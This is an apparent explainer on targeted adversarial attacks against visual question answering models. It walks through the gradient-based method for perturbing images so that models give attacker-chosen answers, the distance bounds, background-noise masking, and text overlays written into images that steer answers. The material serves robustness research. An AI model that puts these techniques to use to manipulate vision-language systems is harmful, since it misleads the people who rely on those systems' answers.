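# Targeted adversarial examples for visual question answering

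## How visual question answering models work and what an adversarial image is

In visual question answering (VQA), a computer program receives an image and a question about it in ordinary words, and returns an answer. A VQA model, nearly always a neural network, has learned to do this from examples. A targeted adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered very slightly so that the model returns an answer the attacker chose in advance. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) carried out what they believed to be the first study of such images against models that combine vision and language, in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*. In one of their examples, the model is asked the colour of a traffic light. It correctly answers "green" for the original photograph but "red" for the altered one, although a person comparing the two would still call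 the light green.

In this example, the original photograph is called the source image, "red" is the target answer, and the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two pictures is the perturbation.

### Choosing an answer from a list

The classic VQA model picks its answer from a fixed list, which makes the task a form of classification. In *VQA* (2015), Agrawal, Lu and colleagues built an early model of this kind using the 1,000 most frequent answers in their dataset, which covered 82.67% of the answers people had given in the training and validation sets. *Co-attending Free-form Regions and Detections with Multi-modal Multiplicative Feature Embedding* (2017) raised the list to 2,000 answers and the coverage to 90.45%. By the time of Xu and colleagues' study, the usual length was 3,000. An attacker can only target answers on the list, because the model doesn't score any others.

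Agrawal and colleagues' model shows the basic steps. A convolutional network, already trained to name objects in photographs, turns the image into a vector of 4,096 numbers. An LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a running memory from word to word, processes the question one word at a time and produces a second vector. The model then converts both vectors to a length of 1,024 and multiplies them entry by entry, a step known as fusion. A few more layers turn the fused vector into one score for each answer on the list, and the model picks the answer with the highest score.

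A single vector for the whole image is a coarse summary when the question is about one small lamp. Many later models therefore keep a grid of vectors, one for each region of the image, and use the question to give each region a weight. The weights add up to one and form an attention map. The model takes the weighted sum of the region vectors before the final fusion. For the traffic-light question, a good model should put most of the weight on the regions that contain the light. The attention map depends on the pixels as well as the question, so a perturbation to the image can change it.

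### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

The raw score of an answer is its logit. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where *z*ᵢ is the logit of answer *i* and the sum runs over the whole list. Suppose the list had only three answers, with the following invented logits before and after an attack.

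| Answer | Logit, source image | Probability | Logit, altered image | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 3.0 | 0.844 | 1.5 | 0.116 |
| red | 1.0 | 0.114 | 3.5 | 0.858 |
| yellow | 0.0 | 0.042 | 0.0 | 0.026 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three would leave them unchanged. The attacker can therefore make progress by raising the logit for "red", lowering the one for "green", or doing both.

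Cross-entropy measures how far the model is from giving a particular answer. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that answer. On the source image, the cross-entropy is −ln 0.844, or 0.17, for "green" and −ln 0.114, or 2.17, for "red". On the altered image, the cross-entropy for "red" drops to 0.15. A model that spread its probability evenly over 3,000 answers would have a cross-entropy of about 8.0 for each.

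Agrawal and colleagues trained their model by adjusting the network's parameters to minimise this quantity for the correct answer. A targeted attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image's pixels to minimise it for the target answer. When the list of possible answers is long, the top answer can have quite a small probability, so Xu and colleagues report both whether the attack succeeded and the adversarial probability, which is the probability of the target answer on the altered image.

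### The two models in the founding study

Xu and colleagues attacked two models that had similar accuracy but very different architectures. The first was MCB (Multimodal Compact Bilinear pooling), which Fukui, Park and colleagues described in *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding* (2016). It uses the same fixed network for every question. A 152-layer convolutional network processes the image, resized to 448 by 448 pixels, and a two-layer LSTM processes the question. In the basic version, each network produces a vector of 2,048 numbers.

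The model's novelty is how it combines the image and question vectors. Multiplying two vectors entry by entry combines each number only with the number in the same position in the other vector. Fukui and colleagues wanted every number in the image vector to interact with every number in the question vector, which gives about 4.2 million products. Connecting all of those to 3,000 answers would take 12.5 billion parameters. To avoid this, they assign each entry of a vector a random sign and a random slot among 16,000, then add up the signed entries in each slot. Convolving the two compressed vectors gives the same result as compressing all 4.2 million products, without computing those products. A last layer maps the resulting 16,000 numbers to the 3,000 answers.

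The full model uses this fusion twice, first to compute the attention map and then to combine the attended image with the question. Attention raised accuracy from 59.83% to 62.50% in Fukui and colleagues' tests on the smaller training set. The same attention step did not improve accuracy when the model fused the two vectors by simply joining them end to end.

An ensemble of seven MCB models won the 2016 VQA challenge with an accuracy of 66.67%. The MCB code page, *vqa mcb*, offers the best single model for download, which has an accuracy of 65.38%. Xu and colleagues took their pre-trained model from that page, so they probably attacked this single model. An ensemble could be harder to attack, since one perturbation would have to work on seven networks together.

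*Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) introduced the second model, End-to-End Module Networks (N2NMN), which assembles a different network for each question from small reusable modules. For "What object is next to the table?" a suitable layout is describe(relocate(find())). The innermost module, *find*, produces an attention map, ideally centred on the table. *Relocate* turns that map into a new one over whatever is nearby, and *describe* takes the image features under the new map and outputs a score for every answer on the list. Other modules count, check whether something exists, intersect two maps or compare them. The names describe intended roles, but each module is a function with learned parameters, and nothing in training forces *find* to locate the table.

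An LSTM predicts the layout from the question as a sequence of module names. It also gives each module its own weighted mix of the question's words, so that *find* can work with "table" and *relocate* with "next to". Ordinary gradient methods can't handle the discrete choice of a layout, so Hu and colleagues trained that part by imitating expert layouts and then by reinforcement learning. An attacker who changes only the image avoids this problem, because the layout depends only on the question. With the layout fixed, the model is an ordinary network whose scores have gradients with respect to the pixels.

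Hu and colleagues measured 64.9% accuracy for N2NMN and 64.7% for MCB on the VQA test questions, using the same image features for both. Because the two models have similar accuracy, comparing them can help show whether structure, rather than general quality, affects resistance to attack.

Today's models mostly generate their answers word by word instead of choosing from a list. *From text to multimodal* (Yigit and Amasyali, 2024) describes the same move to large language models across question answering. An image encoder joined to a language model is called a vision-language model, and the attacker's target for such a model is a sequence of words.

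### What the VQA dataset contains

Both models were trained on the VQA dataset of Agrawal and colleagues (MCB also used data from Visual Genome), and Xu and colleagues drew their test cases from its validation part. The full dataset has 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes and 614,163 questions about them, three for each photograph, as well as a smaller set of clip-art scenes. The people who wrote the questions were told to stump an imaginary "smart robot" that could recognise objects and scenes. Ten other people then answered each question. A model's answer gets full marks if at least three of the ten gave the same answer.

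The answers are short, with 89.32% consisting of a single word, and some are very common. The answer is "yes" or "no" for 38.37% of the questions on photographs, and 58.83% of those answers are "yes". About a quarter of all number answers are "2". A model can exploit these patterns without seeing the image. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, a network that received only the question scored 50.39%, and adding the image raised the score to 57.75%. A network that received only the image scored 28.13%, slightly less than answering "yes" every time. People scored 83.30% when they had both the question and the image, but only 40.81% with the question alone, less than the question-only network.

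This tendency to favour certain answers given the question alone is called the language prior. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) describes an attempt to weaken it by collecting pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers. Models trained on the original dataset did poorly on the balanced one, which suggests they had relied on the prior. The balanced collection became version 2.0 of the VQA dataset, for which the VQA project lists 443,757 training questions and 214,354 validation questions. The prior matters a good deal for an attack that changes only the image, because the question stays the same and the model still tends to favour its usual answers.

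### How small changes to the pixels change the answer

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images with tiny, deliberately chosen changes that cause a network to misclassify them. One classifier labeled several of the paper's altered photographs "ostrich", although they showed very different things. The changes were hard to see even side by side with the originals.

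Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial changes of similar size. Szegedy and colleagues tested a small network on handwritten digits, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Adversarial changes with an average root-mean-square size of 0.058 made the network misclassify every digit in the training set. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network. The direction of a change therefore matters much more than its size, so the attacker needs a way to find the right direction.

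For a given image, question and target answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixels is a list with one number for each pixel value. Each number is how fast the cross-entropy would rise if that value increased slightly. A colour image of 448 by 448 pixels has 602,112 such values. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the whole list in one backward pass.

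In the three-answer example, backpropagation starts from the logits. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is that answer's probability, minus one if the answer is the target. With "red" as the target, this gives +0.844 for "green", −0.886 for "red" and +0.042 for "yellow". To lower the cross-entropy, the score of "red" should rise and the score of "green" should fall at nearly the same rate. Backpropagation carries these gradients back through the fusion, the attention map and the image network to the pixels. Each pixel value should then change slightly in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient.

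Each such change has a tiny effect, but many of them together can have a large one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed this with a single linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If each of *n* inputs rises by ε where its weight is positive and falls by ε where its weight is negative, and the weights have an average magnitude *m*, the output grows by ε*mn*. The total effect therefore grows with *n*, even though no input changes by more than ε. For example, with 602,112 pixel values and weights of equal magnitude, changing each value by one brightness level in this way raises the output by 602,112*m*. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 776*m*.

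Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, but this explanation has not held up well for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its main assumption, that an input and its adversarial version lie in one region where the network is exactly linear. The two lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The gradient still gives the right direction close to the current image, but it becomes less accurate as the image changes. This is a good reason to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each, as Xu and colleagues do.

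Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters. An attacker who has them and can run the network backwards as well as forwards has white-box access. Xu and colleagues had this access to both of their target models, having downloaded MCB and obtained the trained N2NMN by writing to its authors. An attacker with black-box access can at most submit images and questions and see the answers, sometimes with probabilities. They must estimate a useful direction from many queries, or make the altered image on a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target model.

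## The two conditions: a chosen answer and a small change

Xu and colleagues define a targeted adversarial example by two conditions, one on the model's answer and one on the size of the change. Given a source image *x*, a question *Q* and a target answer *y*ᵗ, the attacker looks for an image *x*\* such that

*f*(*x*\*, *Q*) = *y*ᵗ  and  *d*(*x*\*, *x*) ≤ *B*

Here *f* is the VQA model, *d* measures the distance between two images, and *B* is the bound. The model returns its most probable answer. The definition for an ordinary image classifier is the same without *Q*. In VQA the question is part of the target, because making the model answer "red" to a question about a traffic light is a different problem from making it answer "red" to "How many dogs are there?" The question and the target answer form the target pair.

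The definition does not mention the correct answer, so it is easy to apply to thousands of cases, but it also includes some odd ones.

### Forcing one answer or any wrong answer

An untargeted attack only has to make the model wrong. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) call such attacks strictly less powerful than targeted ones. An attacker who can force a particular wrong answer can also cause an error, but one who can cause an error can't always choose the answer. With a list of 3,000 answers, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any of the 2,999 wrong ones, while a targeted attack needs one in particular. For yes/no questions the two are nearly equivalent, since a model that stops answering "yes" will almost always answer "no".

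The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks matters to an attacker who wants a specific answer. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the altered photograph of a stop sign makes both models report a one-way sign. An untargeted attack might have produced "yield" instead, which a driver would respond to differently.

The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on how the target is chosen. Carlini and Wagner distinguish an average case, with the target drawn at random from the incorrect labels, from a best and a worst case, in which the attacker tries the incorrect labels and reports the easiest or the hardest. None of these works well for VQA. A random draw from 3,000 answers would mostly pair questions with answers that don't fit them, such as "What colour is the bus?" with "tennis". Xu and colleagues therefore took most of their target pairs from the VQA validation set, where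 people had given that answer to that question, though usually about another photograph.

They also report the attack success rate, the percentage of triples (source image, question, target answer) for which the model returns exactly the target answer. An adversarial probability above one half guarantees success, but a much lower one can be enough. In one of their failed attacks, the top answer had a probability of only 4.2%, so a target answer at 5% would have succeeded. The success rate would count that the same as a success at 99%. They therefore also plot the adversarial probability as a cumulative curve, which shows, for each value, the share of attacks that ended at or below it. A lower curve means that more attacks ended with a high probability for the target answer.

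### Cases that strain the answer condition

Under exact matching, an answer counts as a failure if its wording differs from the target, even if it means the same thing. The supplemental material to *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* includes the question "Where is the boy's shadow?" with the target answer "to left". After the attack, both models answered "left" for all five source images, and all ten attempts counted as failures. For another question, the target was "navy", and N2NMN's answer of "military" on one image also counted as a failure. Xu and colleagues conclude that their success rates are, if anything, too low. A human judge could accept such answers, but would have to decide whether "military" means "navy". For an untargeted attack, exact matching can overcount successes, because a change from "left" to "to left" would count as a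 success even though the meaning is the same.

Some answers in the training set are mistakes, which would make poor targets. Xu and colleagues noticed that many answers appearing fewer than three times with their question were typing errors, such as "kitten" for "kitchen". They removed every answer below that threshold before choosing the target pairs for their test with the widest range of questions.

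Sometimes the question has nothing to do with the image. The test set VQA-A combines 6,000 target pairs with five randomly chosen photographs, giving 30,000 triples, and nobody checked that the questions suited the photographs. Asked "What are the people there for?" about the five unaltered images, MCB answered "baseball", "flying kites", "airplane", "tennis" and "elephants". The definition still applies to these triples, but often there is no correct answer for the attack to replace. In those cases, a success shows that the attacker can steer the model's output, but not that the attacker can override a correct answer.

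The much smaller Gold set is the relevant evidence for that. Xu and colleagues built its 100 triples by hand, choosing questions that both models answered correctly and target answers that made sense for the question but were wrong for the image. The attack succeeded on all 100 triples with both models, although with only 100 attempts per model, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

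The model may also give the target answer on the unmodified image, which then satisfies both conditions at a distance of zero. The Gold set excludes such cases by construction, but the published procedure for VQA-A has no step that does. Xu and colleagues took 1,000 very common and 1,000 very rare questions and paired each with three different answers. The model gives only one answer to each question about an image, so at most a third of the triples can succeed without any change to the image. The lowest success rate for their attack on any of the five images was 94.25%. If a full third of the triples had succeeded this way, the rate on the rest would still be about 91%.

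VQA-B, which combines ten target pairs with 5,000 photographs, has no such limit. One of its pairs is the question "Is it raining?" with the answer "no", which a VQA model probably already gives for most unaltered photographs.

*Mimic and Fool* (Chaturvedi and Garain, 2019) shows how large this effect can get. The attack reverses the usual goal by starting from an entirely black image and adding noise until the model gives the same answer as it does for a real photograph. Before any noise was added, N2NMN already gave the same answer for 1,707 of 5,208 image-question pairs, or about 33%. Chaturvedi and Garain discarded these pairs and counted 3,049 successes among the remaining 3,501, a rate of 87.1%. Counting the discarded pairs as successes would have raised the rate to 91.3%. The difference is small because the attack succeeds so often, but for a weak attack, such pairs could make up most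 of the reported successes.

### Answers that change without an attacker

Ordinary image processing can also change a model's answer. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made photographs and diagrams brighter or darker by about half a photographic stop and asked four vision-language models physics questions about them. The answer changed for 9.6% of the questions with GPT-5.5, 21.7% with Claude Opus 4.8, 47.6% with Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% with Gemma-3-12B. These figures overstate the effect of a single shift, because each image went through up to 15 random exposure shifts and counted as flipped if any of them changed the answer. On the flipped inputs, the two smaller models were right only about 30% of the time.

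*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) applied 27 mild changes to each image, including shifts of a few pixels, cropping, padding, rescaling and rotation. A single change altered the answer in 4–9% of cases, depending on the model, but with all 27 tried, the answer changed at least once for about a third of the images for most of the models. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), the corresponding share of images was 37.6% for the small model Qwen3-VL-2B.

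Small sideways shifts changed GPT-4o's answer for 19% of the images on which Rosenfeld and colleagues tested it. In one of their examples with another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the answer to whether a picture shows two monarch butterflies changes from "yes" to "no" when the picture is shifted two pixels to the left.

Harmless changes to an image can also flip a model's answer, which is a good reason to prefer targeted attacks when measuring what an attacker can do. An untargeted attack that succeeds on a third of images, after trying a few dozen candidates for each, may have done no better than random shifts. Accidental flips rarely land on one particular answer out of 3,000, but they often do when the question has only two or four possible answers, as in many current benchmarks. If a flip on a four-option question went to a random other option, it would hit the target one time in three. A targeted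 study on such questions therefore needs to measure, as a control, how often harmless processing alone produces the target answer.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also tried a much cruder change, writing red text such as *Answer "No"* near the middle of the image. In one test, this lowered accuracy from 73% to 52% on questions whose correct answer was "yes". With GPT-4o, such text overlays changed the answer at least once for 92% of the images. This targeted attack meets the answer condition but is not designed to meet the distance condition, since anyone can see the red text.

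### Four ways to measure the change

Let δ be the perturbation, *x*\* − *x*, and *N* the number of values in it. Studies of adversarial images mostly use one of four measures of the size of δ.

- The L0 norm is the number of pixels that differ at all. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once, even if all three of its values change.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation, √(Σδᵢ²).
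- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|.
- The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is √(Σδᵢ²/*N*), which equals the L2 norm divided by √*N*.

Xu and colleagues use RMSE with *B* = 20, with pixel values from 0 to 255. They took the measure from *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), a study of image classifiers. For images of the same size, RMSE and L2 rank perturbations in the same order. Unlike L2, RMSE doesn't grow just because the image has more pixels.

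Comparing distances across studies requires checking their units. Carlini and Wagner report distances on a scale from 0 to 1, so a change of 20 brightness levels becomes 20/255, or 0.078. They also call the L2 distance "root-mean-square" in passing, although their formula does not divide by *N*.

For a colour image of 448 by 448 pixels, *N* is 602,112 and √*N* is about 776. The table compares three perturbations of such an image on the 0–255 scale.

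| Perturbation | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L∞ | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 8 | 200,704 | 6,208 | 8 | 8 |
| Every value changes by 20 | 200,704 | 15,519 | 20 | 20 |
| A square of 35 by 35 pixels goes from black to white | 1,225 | 15,459 | 255 | 19.9 |

A limit on L∞, written ε∞, also limits RMSE, because the average squared change can't exceed the largest. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, give 8/255 as the usual limit in robustness tests. Under that limit RMSE is at most 8, so *B* = 20 is a loose bound by current standards, allowing two and a half times as much.

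The reverse conversion fails because a limit on RMSE barely restricts any single value. The white square, for example, covers 0.6% of the image and is obvious on a dark background, yet it passes at *B* = 20.

Xu and colleagues produced images much closer to their sources than the bound required. The supplemental material reports an average distance below 10, which is not far above the maximum that 8/255 permits. However, a few distortions could have been much larger than the average, and individual pixel values could have changed by much more than 8.

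### Why not look for the smallest change?

Earlier work usually minimised distance. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the closest image that a classifier would give the target label, and Carlini and Wagner's attack also trades distance against success. Xu and colleagues only require the distance to stay within *B*, which they enforce with a penalty that takes effect near the bound.

They argue that the distance condition is meant to keep the altered image looking like the original, so if every image within the bound looks the same to a person, an image at distance 5 is no better than one at distance 9. Pulling the image closer to the original, however, tends to undo the changes that produced the target answer. For example, if the attacker could reach a target probability of either 0.30 at distance 5 or 0.95 at distance 9, a method that minimises distance may produce the first. In the preprint,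 Xu and colleagues add that such a method can miss an adversarial image that lies slightly further from the original.

Experiments with image classifiers support the idea that extra distortion helps an attacker. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (2021) describes a test in which several attack algorithms all stopped when RMSE reached 15. Their altered images fooled nine other models at nearly the same rate, whichever algorithm had made them. The size of the change seemed to matter more for transfer than the algorithm used. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* also describes a trade-off between distortion and transfer.

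Minimising the distance is still useful, because the smallest distance at which an attack succeeds measures how robust a model is. Carlini and Wagner treat the amount of distortion needed as the key question. A bounded attack shows only whether it succeeds at one value of *B*. On the Gold set, the attack succeeds every time against both MCB and N2NMN, so the success rate can't separate them, while minimal distances might. Xu and colleagues instead compare the adversarial probabilities, which is reasonable but measures how sure the model becomes when the attack has its full allowance, rather than how small a change is enough to alter the model's answer.

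So the choice depends on the goal. Bounding the change seems to me the natural choice for showing that an attacker can force an answer, as long as the images within the bound look alike.

### Do all images within the bound look alike?

Strictly speaking, they don't, given the white square. A gradient-based attack is unlikely to produce that square, since it usually spreads its changes over the whole image. Xu and colleagues also found their own altered images hard to tell from the originals by eye. Experiments with larger groups of viewers had more mixed results, but they all tested L∞ limits, not an RMSE of 20, so they are only a rough guide.

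In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared original and altered images side by side and rated the difference from 1 (imperceptible) to 3 (perceptible and annoying). The average rating stayed below 2 when changes were limited to between 1 and 8 brightness levels, and rose above 2.5 at limits of 16 and 32. An average just under 2 still means that many viewers noticed a difference. When Redgrave and Czajka asked people to identify altered images, participants almost always missed the smallest changes but caught those at 4/255 and 8/255 fairly often.

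*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports lower detection. Its participants saw 50 images, half of them altered, without the originals beside them. They identified 42% of the altered images at a limit of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. The lack of originals probably explains part of the difference, since noise is easier to spot next to the clean image.

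A second experiment in the same study bears more directly on the premise. Ten participants looked at 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all made with the same limit of 16/255. The researchers told them that half the images were altered, although all were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the remaining two. The test was small, but it suggests that images made under the same limit can differ a lot in how altered they look, so it isn't safe to assume that changes within the limit are invisible.

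Computed measures of similarity support the same caution. One such measure, SSIM, compares local structure and equals 1 for identical images. *RAID* (2025) reports that SSIM averaged 0.85 across its dataset of altered images at a limit of 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, and it declines to call any of these changes imperceptible.

<br>

The bound also excludes many images that a person would accept as the same photograph. A two-pixel shift is barely visible, but it greatly changes many pixel values near edges. Half a stop of extra exposure would raise a value of 100 to about 141 if the software scales pixel values directly. Changes of that size across the image are far outside *B* = 20.

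Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance matches human perception perfectly. The definition allows any distance *d*, so a better one could be substituted without changing anything else. One candidate is LPIPS, which compares a trained network's responses to the two images. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), LPIPS computed with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with human perception of a range of attacks.

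### Limiting where the change may fall

The distance condition should keep the correct answer the same as well as hide the change. If an attack repainted the traffic light red, "red" would be the correct answer. *Attacking vqa systems via adversarial background noise* (Chaturvedi and Garain, 2020) addresses this by restricting the noise to background pixels.

One can write such a constraint with a mask *M* that equals 1 on protected pixels and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the perturbation by 1 − *M* sets it to zero on the protected pixels. Redgrave and Czajka use the same operation to protect the important parts of images while training more robust classifiers. Unlike the mask, an L0 limit restricts how many pixels change but lets the attacker pick them.

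Chaturvedi and Garain attacked N2NMN and the MAC network (Memory, Attention and Composition) with two kinds of target. A same-category target is the kind of answer the question calls for, such as another number for "How many people are in the photo?", while a different-category target is some other kind of answer. In an example from the supplementary material for *Attacking VQA Systems via Adversarial Background Noise*, N2NMN answers that question with "1" on the original image, "6" after a same-category attack and "brown" after a different-category attack.

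On 1,000 image-question pairs from CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple solids, the same-category attack succeeded every time against both the MAC network and N2NMN. The different-category attack succeeded in 73.9% of cases against the MAC network but only 22.3% against N2NMN. On SHAPES, a simpler synthetic dataset, the success rate against N2NMN was 68.9%. Chaturvedi and Garain report that the same-category attack also had a high success rate on 500 pairs from version 2.0 of the VQA dataset, whose photographs are much more varied.

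Chaturvedi's (2022) doctoral thesis, *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Systems*, says in summary that background noise easily fools VQA systems into answers of either kind. The same-category results support this, but a 22.3% success rate is too low to call easy. Some of the failed attacks came close. For example, when N2NMN was asked for the colour of an object and the target was "cube", it answered "cylinder". The attack had moved the model's answer from colours to shapes but not to the target shape, so exact matching rightly counts it as a failure.

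The same-category successes are informative because the noise never touched the objects. For a question about an object's shape or colour, a person looking only at that object would have the same evidence before and after the attack. The mask gives weaker protection for questions about the background, such as whether it is raining. The noise can also still be visible under a mask, and it may well be easier to see on the plain backdrop of a CLEVR scene than in a busy photograph, so an attacker who wants to go unnoticed still needs to limit its size.

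## Turning the conditions into an objective that can be minimised

The answer condition gives an optimiser nothing to follow. The model's answer either is the target or isn't, and a slightly different image nearly always gets the same answer as before, so the answer alone doesn't show which pixels to change. Attackers therefore minimise something that varies smoothly with the pixels, usually the cross-entropy of the target answer. For a source image *x* and an altered image *x*′, the problem becomes

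minimise −ln *p*(*t*)  subject to  *d*(*x*′, *x*) ≤ *B*

where *p*(*t*) is the probability of the target answer *t* when the model receives *x*′ and the question *Q*.

Searching for an adversarial image within a fixed bound on the change is easier than searching for the closest one. As *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) explains, the bound restricts only the perturbation, so an attacker can enforce it by projection, which moves the image back inside the bound after each step. In the search for the closest adversarial image, the constraint is on the model's prediction, and no simple projection can enforce it.

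Xu and colleagues use a penalty instead, which leaves a single function to minimise with ordinary gradient steps.

### The three terms

The supplemental material to *Fooling Vision and Language Models* gives the full objective. With *c* for the current answer, meaning the model's most probable answer on *x*′, it is

ξ(*x*′) = −ln *p*(*t*) + λ₁ · 1(*c* ≠ *t*) · (τ + ln *p*(*c*)) + λ₂ · ReLU(*d*(*x*′, *x*) − *B* + ε)

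- The target term, −ln *p*(*t*), is the cross-entropy of the target answer.
- The current-answer term falls as the current answer becomes less probable. The factor 1(*c* ≠ *t*) equals 1 while the current answer differs from the target and 0 once they match, so the term disappears when the attack succeeds. The constant τ is ln *K*, where *K* is the number of answers on the list, and it keeps the term from going below zero.
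- The distance penalty uses the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The penalty is zero until the distance reaches *B* − ε and then grows in proportion to the excess.

Xu and colleagues set λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 10 and ε = 2, and *B* is 20 as before. For a list of 3,000 answers, τ is about 8.0. Here ε is a safety margin on the RMSE, but many studies of adversarial images use it for the maximum change to any pixel value, which is written ε∞ above.

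The supplemental material describes *c* at one point as the prediction on the original image, but the algorithm recomputes it at every iteration. If *c* stayed fixed at "green" after the model's prediction had changed to "yellow", the attack would keep lowering the probability of an answer the model no longer predicted. The term would also turn negative if the probability of "green" fell below one in 3,000.

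### The gap between two logits

With λ₁ = 1, the target term and the current-answer term combine into something simpler. Softmax makes the log-probability of any answer equal to its logit minus a quantity that is the same for every answer, namely the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels that shared quantity. While the target is still losing, therefore,

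−ln *p*(*t*) + τ + ln *p*(*c*) = τ + *z*(*c*) − *z*(*t*)

The sum is a constant, τ, plus the logit of the current answer minus the logit of the target. In the traffic light example with three possible answers, "green" has a logit of 3.0 and "red" a logit of 1.0 on the source image, and τ is ln 3, or 1.10. The target term is 2.17 and the current-answer term is 1.10 − 0.17 = 0.93. They add up to 3.10, which is τ plus the logit difference of 2.0.

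The next table follows an invented attack on a model with 3,000 answers.

| Stage | Current answer | Target | Target term | Current-answer term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source image | 0.60 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Partway | 0.45 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 10.2 |
| Tie, target about to win | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Just after the target wins | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Later | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

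In the last two rows, the current answer is the target. The sum drops from 8.0 to 1.2 when the target becomes the most probable answer, although the probabilities barely change at that point. Gradient steps can't use this drop because it is a discontinuous jump, and the gradient only measures the slope on either side of it. The optimiser reaches the tie only by shrinking the logit gap, and the constant τ doesn't affect the direction or size of any step.

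Adding the current-answer term changes the direction of the steps. With the target term alone, the derivatives with respect to the logits on the source image in the table are −0.999 for the target, +0.60 for the current answer and +0.399 in total for the other 2,998 answers, so two-fifths of the downward push goes to answers that aren't leading. With both terms, the derivatives are −1 for the target, +1 for the current answer and 0 for every other answer. For the traffic light, the corresponding values change from −0.886, +0.844 and +0.042 to −1, +1 and 0.

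If another wrong answer gets the highest logit, it becomes the current answer at the next iteration, and the push applies to it instead. The objective's value doesn't jump, because the two wrong answers have equal logits when they swap.

Carlini and Wagner also found this logit gap the most effective function to minimise in their attack, while cross-entropy alone came last of the seven they compared. But once the target has the highest logit, Xu and colleagues' objective returns to plain cross-entropy, which keeps raising the target's probability. This effect weakens as the probability rises, because the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit shrinks from −0.70 at a probability of 0.30 to −0.05 at 0.95.

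Xu and colleagues found that λ₁ = 1 worked well in most cases, and the derivatives offer a possible explanation. An answer that is neither the target nor the current answer has a derivative of (1 − λ₁) times its probability. If λ₁ is below 1, some of the attack's effort goes into lowering the probabilities of these answers, even though they aren't in the lead. If λ₁ is above 1, the derivative is negative, so the attack raises their probabilities instead. This lowers the current answer's probability but doesn't help the target, and it can put another wrong answer in first place.

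### A penalty that starts before the bound

With the published settings, the distance penalty is zero up to a distance of 18 and rises by 10 for each unit beyond that, so it is 20 at distance 20. In the invented attack, the target and current-answer terms together start at 14.4 and can't fall below zero. Moving from the source image to distance 20 would therefore raise the objective by more than those terms could lower it.

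Penalising only the excess distance works quite differently from penalising all distance with a fixed weight. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that a fixed-weight penalty can fail badly. In their example, *x* is an angle between 0° and 90°, and the task is to minimise cos *x* while keeping sin *x* at or below a limit. The cosine falls as the angle grows, so if the limit is 0.5, the best permitted angle is 30°, where the cosine is 0.866.

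If we replace the limit with a term of fixed weight *w*, we minimise cos *x* + *w* sin *x*. For any *w* below 1, the minimum is at 90°, which breaks the limit. For any *w* above 1, it is at 0°, which respects the limit but gives the largest possible cosine. No weight gives 30°. Ramirez and colleagues explain that this can happen whenever the trade-off between the two quantities is not convex. They exclude penalties on violations from their criticism.

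Such a penalty does solve the example. The objective becomes cos *x* + *w* · ReLU(sin *x* − 0.5). Up to 30°, the penalty is zero and the total falls to 0.866. From 30° to 90°, the total is a concave curve, so its lowest point is at one of the ends, either 0.866 at 30° or 0.5*w* at 90°. For any *w* above about 1.73, the minimum is therefore at exactly 30°.

A penalty is exact when a large enough finite weight gives the same solution as the constraint. Dolgopolik (2018), in *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions*, shows that an exact penalty generally needs a kink where it begins. A squared penalty has no kink, and its slope at the limit is zero. In the example, the cosine is still falling at 30°, so a squared penalty would always let the angle go slightly past it.

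The slope of Xu and colleagues' penalty jumps from 0 to 10 at distance 18. Beyond that point, moving the image further from the original lowers the objective only if the other two terms together fall by more than 10 per unit of distance.

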